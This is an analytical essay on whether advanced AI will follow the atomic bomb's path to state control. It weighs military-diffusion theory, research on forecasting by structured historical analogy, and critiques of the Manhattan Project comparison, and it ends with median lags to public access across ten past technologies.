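Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and Gibbons argues that the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would be less direct, because it would come from people who later misused the model, but she thinks both cases show the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

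Her comparison is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a government project partly because he distrusts chief executives. He argues that courts, laws and a professional military have restrained state power for centuries, while the special governing arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test. This is a strong argument for government in general, but the example closest to his own is nuclear launch orders, and American law leaves those to the president alone. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Moving AI from a company to the state would not by itself spread the responsibility.

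### Would commercial AI spread faster among armies?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies which countries will benefit from military AI. His theory is that a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or forces armed forces to reorganise, and usually spreads faster if companies can also sell the underlying technology to civilians. In the nineteenth century, merchants wanted railways to move goods, so countries across Europe built them, and no army could keep railways to itself. Stealth technology had no civilian buyers, and only a few states acquired it.

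According to Horowitz, if armies can adapt commercial models, many countries will catch up quickly and the first to use AI will soon lose its advantage. But if the most important military systems have no civilian equivalent, or if training them takes more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders could stay ahead for much longer. Software that coordinates a whole battle might have no civilian equivalent, and military AI must also withstand enemies who try to deceive it.

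He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, but today's leading models are much more general. So far, the evidence from these models supports parts of both possibilities. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by months, and any army can download one. But very few companies can afford to train a leading model, and only vetted users have access to the newest hacking models.

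His examples also show that having a technology first may not be enough. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy mostly wanted aircraft to help battleships aim their guns. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and gained far more from them. Similarly, an army could buy the same AI as its rival and still lose if it refused to change how it fought.

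His argument concerns access for foreign armies rather than the public, but the two are connected. If an army relies on commercial AI, its government has less reason to ban the civilian version. American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War similarly benefited from a civilian market in GPS receivers. By 2025 Horowitz had also turned against the nuclear comparison. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz 2025), written with a co-author, argues that the comparison raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for each industry.

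### What would settle the disagreements?

Future events could decide most of these disputes.

| Disagreement | What would decide it |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner expects a government project, while his critics expect the government to remain a customer | Whether, by the end of 2028, officials decide what the leading companies may train and researchers need clearances to work on it |
| Aschenbrenner treats advanced AI as a weapon, while his critics treat it as an ingredient like electricity | Whether a state that obtained a leading model's weights could soon do serious military damage without much extra software, data or equipment |
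| Horowitz's two possibilities: military AI spreads quickly, or the leaders stay ahead | How many years pass between one army's first effective use of an AI system and its rivals' use of a comparable one |
| Tooze thinks financial interests make AI hard to stop, while Aschenbrenner expects security to come first | Whether, after a serious incident, the government keeps a profitable model off the market for many months, rather than the few weeks of June 2026 |
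| Companies may release their best models to earn money, or keep them for their own research | Whether the time between a model's first use inside a company and its public release grows, which outsiders can measure only if companies disclose both dates |

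## How reliable is forecasting by historical analogy?

Structured historical comparisons have improved forecasts in a few experiments, mostly about conflicts and consumer behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested whether they can predict how soon a technology will reach the public. Officials have often relied on one or two vivid cases, and people who write about AI tend to do the same. A forecaster could instead start with all ten technologies scored against the four-part test, but the central estimate could range from under nine years to never, depending on which cases were kept.

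### Predicting how conflicts end

People often forecast by remembering a similar event and assuming that the new one will end the same way. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined version on eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a military stand-off over water. It had four steps:

1. Each expert read about the conflict and listed similar cases from the past.
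2. The expert rated how closely each case resembled the conflict.
3. The expert matched the outcome of each case to one of the conflict's possible outcomes.
4. An administrator worked out the forecast from these answers.

In *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, Armstrong and Green advise consulting about ten experts. An administrator then takes the outcome of each expert's closest analogy and forecasts the most common one. Having an administrator do this presumably stops experts from listing analogies and then following their first instinct anyway.

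In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), Kesten Green had compared the same approach with other methods, including consulting specialists in game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and having students act out each conflict. The table combines results from both works.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Game theorists | About a third |
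| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who listed at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies helped, but the samples were small. In the thesis, 41 experts working alone made 60 forecasts with structured analogies and 96 without. By a rough calculation, the true improvement in accuracy could be from slightly below zero to nearly 30 percentage points. That range is probably too narrow, because all the forecasts concerned the same eight conflicts.

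The 60% figure suggests that analogies are more reliable when the expert knows several cases, including one at first hand. But some conflicts resemble many others, which would make it easier for experts to list two cases and may also make the outcome easier to predict by any method. The conflicts themselves could therefore explain part of the improvement. The thesis found no sign that expertise in general made forecasts more accurate. The two findings are compatible if experts benefit from having worked on a similar dispute rather than from their general knowledge of disputes.

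### Do these results apply to technology?

Later tests produced mixed results. Armstrong and Green describe one in which structured analogies reduced error by only 8% in forecasts about encouraging students to buy laptops and offering parents a certificate in internet safety. In another test, raters predicted the box-office takings of 19 unreleased films by choosing similar films from a database. After adjustments for advertising and sequels, the errors in these predictions were less than half those of statistical models.

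Armstrong and Green put the average reduction in error across ten comparisons at about 40%, which looks too high. In the eight conflicts, the share of wrong forecasts fell from 68% to 54%, a reduction of about a fifth. Their average seems to count the relative increase in correct forecasts, which is larger, as a reduction in error.

The closest test to a technology forecast concerned a space mission. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, disguised a real European mission to another planet and asked business students how many of its scientific objectives it would achieve. The students chose from five ranges, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right. Of those using unaided judgement, 22.6% chose correctly, compared with 27.3% of those using a simplified form of structured analogies. Both percentages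 correspond to 12 correct answers, from groups of 53 and 44 students respectively.

Groups that discussed their analogies did much better, at 57.1% (four of seven groups). They had two hours for the task, while students working alone with analogies had 15 minutes. The groups also had laptops and internet access, so they could have looked up earlier missions or even recognised this one. The result is encouraging, but it comes from very few groups and conflicts with Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration did not help.

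Forecasting when the public will get a technology is harder than any of these tasks because the forecaster has to predict a number of years instead of choosing from a short list. There are also fewer precedents, since there have been thousands of pay disputes but very few projects like the atomic bomb. The experts who did best in the conflict study had direct experience of a similar case, and almost nobody now working on AI has helped bring a secret military technology to the public.

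A structured procedure still leaves much room for bias. Green and Armstrong used theirs to compare public alarm about global warming with 26 earlier alarms. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two that he knew about, on electrical wiring and on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. He thought both risks too limited to compare with climate change. Green and Armstrong had also coded the radon warnings as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon was good for people. Gelman, who had studied radon, understood that it caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. A reader of his article noticed that none of the 26 alarms had been coded as an accurate forecast, so whatever formula Green and Armstrong then used could hardly have predicted that the warnings about climate change would prove right.

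### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

Most decision-makers never use a formal procedure. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used official records and interviews to study how American leaders decided to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South in 1965. They often mentioned Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong found that the Korean War influenced them most.

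Khong argues that officials used analogies to make decisions, not only to justify them in speeches. Analogies helped them define a problem, assess the stakes and find possible policies, then judge each policy's chances of success, morality and risks. The Korean War seemed to them to show that American forces could save the southern half of a divided country from communism. It also made them wary of provoking China, which had entered that war in 1950 after American troops advanced towards its border. Khong thinks these lessons explain why President Lyndon Johnson's government chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war in Vietnam over both withdrawal and a much heavier attack.

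George Ball, a senior State Department official, had already explained in an October 1964 memorandum why Vietnam was different from Korea. In Korea, but not in Vietnam, the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable South Korean government to support and an open invasion to repel. Ball thought France's experience in Vietnam was a better guide, but his colleagues largely dismissed it because they considered France a weaker and less determined power.

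Khong draws on psychology to explain why such corrections often fail. People tend to choose a past case for its obvious similarities, and after accepting it, they interpret new information to fit it. He explains persuasively how officials reasoned, but his account can't show how often analogies mislead, because he chose a war that went badly. Ball also reasoned by analogy, and his forecast was much better. Officials in 1965 had both the right comparison and the wrong one available, and had to choose between them before they knew the outcome.

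### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Decision-makers should first separate what they know about the present from what is unclear and what they presume. Then they should write down how it resembles the past case and how it differs before drawing a lesson.

One example is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at an army base in New Jersey died of a flu that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but no epidemic came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. A list of differences between 1976 and 1918 would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not have for the pneumonia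 that often followed flu.

Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would change the plan, a question that Russell Alexander, a public health professor, put to the government's advisers during the scare. A forecaster who expects AI to repeat the history of the bomb could answer it by naming an event that would show the comparison was failing.

Listing the similarities and differences between two technologies is sensible and takes little effort, though no experiment appears to have measured whether it makes forecasts more accurate. A list also doesn't show which differences matter. Bombs need fissile material and AI models do not, and this difference probably affects public access more than a dozen similarities do. A forecaster can know this only by already understanding why bombs stayed under government control.

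### What is the nuclear comparison good for?

Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, do for AI roughly what Neustadt and May advise. Writing in about 2019, they object that people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI borrow the original's authority and imply that the new project will succeed too. They trace the original's success to unusual conditions:

- Physicists had worked out most of the necessary science before the project began, whereas researchers still do not understand the principles of intelligence.
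- Its goal was clear, and everybody could tell when a bomb had exploded. Researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI.
- Refugees from Europe and wartime recruitment brought many of the world's best physicists into one effort, while AI experts work for competing companies.
- It received about $30 billion in today's money, far more than any single AI project they knew of.
- Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

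The difference in spending has since disappeared, as several technology companies now each spend more than that on data centres in a year. But the objection that the analogy implies success still applies. Martin and Halina mention the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its expected cost reached $12 billion. It was also a huge scientific project, but nobody seeking money for AI compares their plan to it.

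The one similarity they accept is that the atomic scientists could not control how governments used their invention. Several of these scientists had urged the government in the Franck Report not to use the bomb in war, but it used the bomb anyway.

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works on AI and nuclear history, agrees that the two fields differ greatly but argues that comparing them can be useful even so. Nuclear history is a source of concepts, for example. Mutual assured destruction was the idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state trying to dominate through AI would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres and might therefore hold back.

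In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warns that rivals would see a similar AI agreement the same way. Hatz thinks the plan is also a useful precedent, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful technology. Someone who proposes international control of AI chips can therefore cite it as evidence that the idea is not absurd.

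This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, and it partly answers Martin and Halina, since a comparison with a failed plan doesn't draw on past success. It is a weaker defence of forecasting, because a concept or policy option doesn't predict anything by itself. The lesson of the Baruch Plan, that rivals will reject an unequal agreement, is a prediction, but it rests on one case. Hatz acknowledges this limitation and notes that we can't rerun history to see what would have happened under another policy. She also points out that early works mostly studied the 1940s, while later ones turned to inspections and treaties. AI may be changing so fast that a different part of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the current one.

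Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments later regulated. That comparison may describe AI better, but it also implies a forecast of gradual, widespread change. People who compare AI with the atomic bomb are more likely to expect a sudden breakthrough and state control.

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies in five groups, sorted by the aspect of AI they emphasise, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). They include fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas is reported as contrasting AI as a "critical strategic asset" with AI as a "generally enabling technology". Governments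 usually guard strategic assets and encourage people to use enabling technologies, so the two labels suggest opposite forecasts about public access. Maas regards neither as strictly right or wrong, but warns that the choice could determine policy.

### A forecast from ten technologies

Using several cases should be safer than relying on one. Of the ten technologies scored earlier, seven reached the public. The time from first working version to first public or business use was 1 year for the laser, 6 for computers descended from ENIAC, 7 for GPS, 10 for the aeroplane, 12 for nuclear power, 18 for public-key cryptography and 20 for the internet. The median is 10 years, and the range is 1 to 20.

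If these seven technologies and AI were random draws from the same population, AI would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eighth in speed. It would have a one-in-eight chance of being faster than all seven and the same chance of being slower than all seven, which leaves a 75% chance that its lag would fall between 1 and 20 years. This forecast is very wide, and it still assumes too much. The seven are not a random sample, because people remember the technologies that spread.

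The forecast also changes when a forecaster makes other reasonable choices about which cases to include. One forecaster could drop the laser because the first laser did not come from a secret project, or the internet because it was never secret. Another could include the atomic bomb, Colossus and stealth aircraft, which never reached the public while they were useful. If these three are placed after the slowest of the other seven, the median of the ten cases is 15 years, halfway between the fifth (12 years) and the sixth (18 years).

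| Cases counted | Median lag | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The seven that reached the public | 10 years | 1 to 20 years |
| The seven, without the laser | 11 years | 6 to 20 years |
| The seven, without the internet | 8.5 years | 1 to 18 years |
| All ten | 15 years | 1 year to never |
| All ten, without the laser | 18 years | 6 years to never |
| All ten, without Colossus | 12 years | 1 year to never |
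| The five that were secret and military from the start | Never | 6 years to never |
| The seven, counting everyday use | 14 years | 7 to 30 years |
| All ten, counting everyday use | 19 years | 7 years to never |

Removing one case from the seven moves the median by at most a year and a half. Removing one from the full ten moves it by three years in either direction. If only the five technologies that were secret and military from the start are kept, the median becomes "never", because three of them never reached the public. These five match the popular story about AI most closely.

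The last two rows change the kind of access, measuring the lag to the laser's first use in a supermarket (14 years) and to the first home computer kit (30 years). This raises the median for the seven technologies from 10 years to 14. GPS keeps its original figure of seven years, although surveyors were not ordinary consumers. A GPS lag of up to 14 years would leave the median at 14, and a longer one could raise it to 18 at most.

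Some lags would be much shorter if they were measured to public knowledge instead of public use. The atomic bomb, which never reached public use, would have a lag of less than a month, the time between the first test and the Smyth Report.

The starting date for AI matters even more. The public got most of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities 63 days after Anthropic announced it, faster than any of the ten technologies. A ten-year lag would have delayed them until 2036. A defender of the forecast could reply that Mythos was only a new model of an existing technology. ChatGPT reached the public about five years after the transformer's publication in 2017, which is within the range, but 64 years after the Navy demonstrated the perceptron in 1958, which is more than three times the longest lag among the seven.
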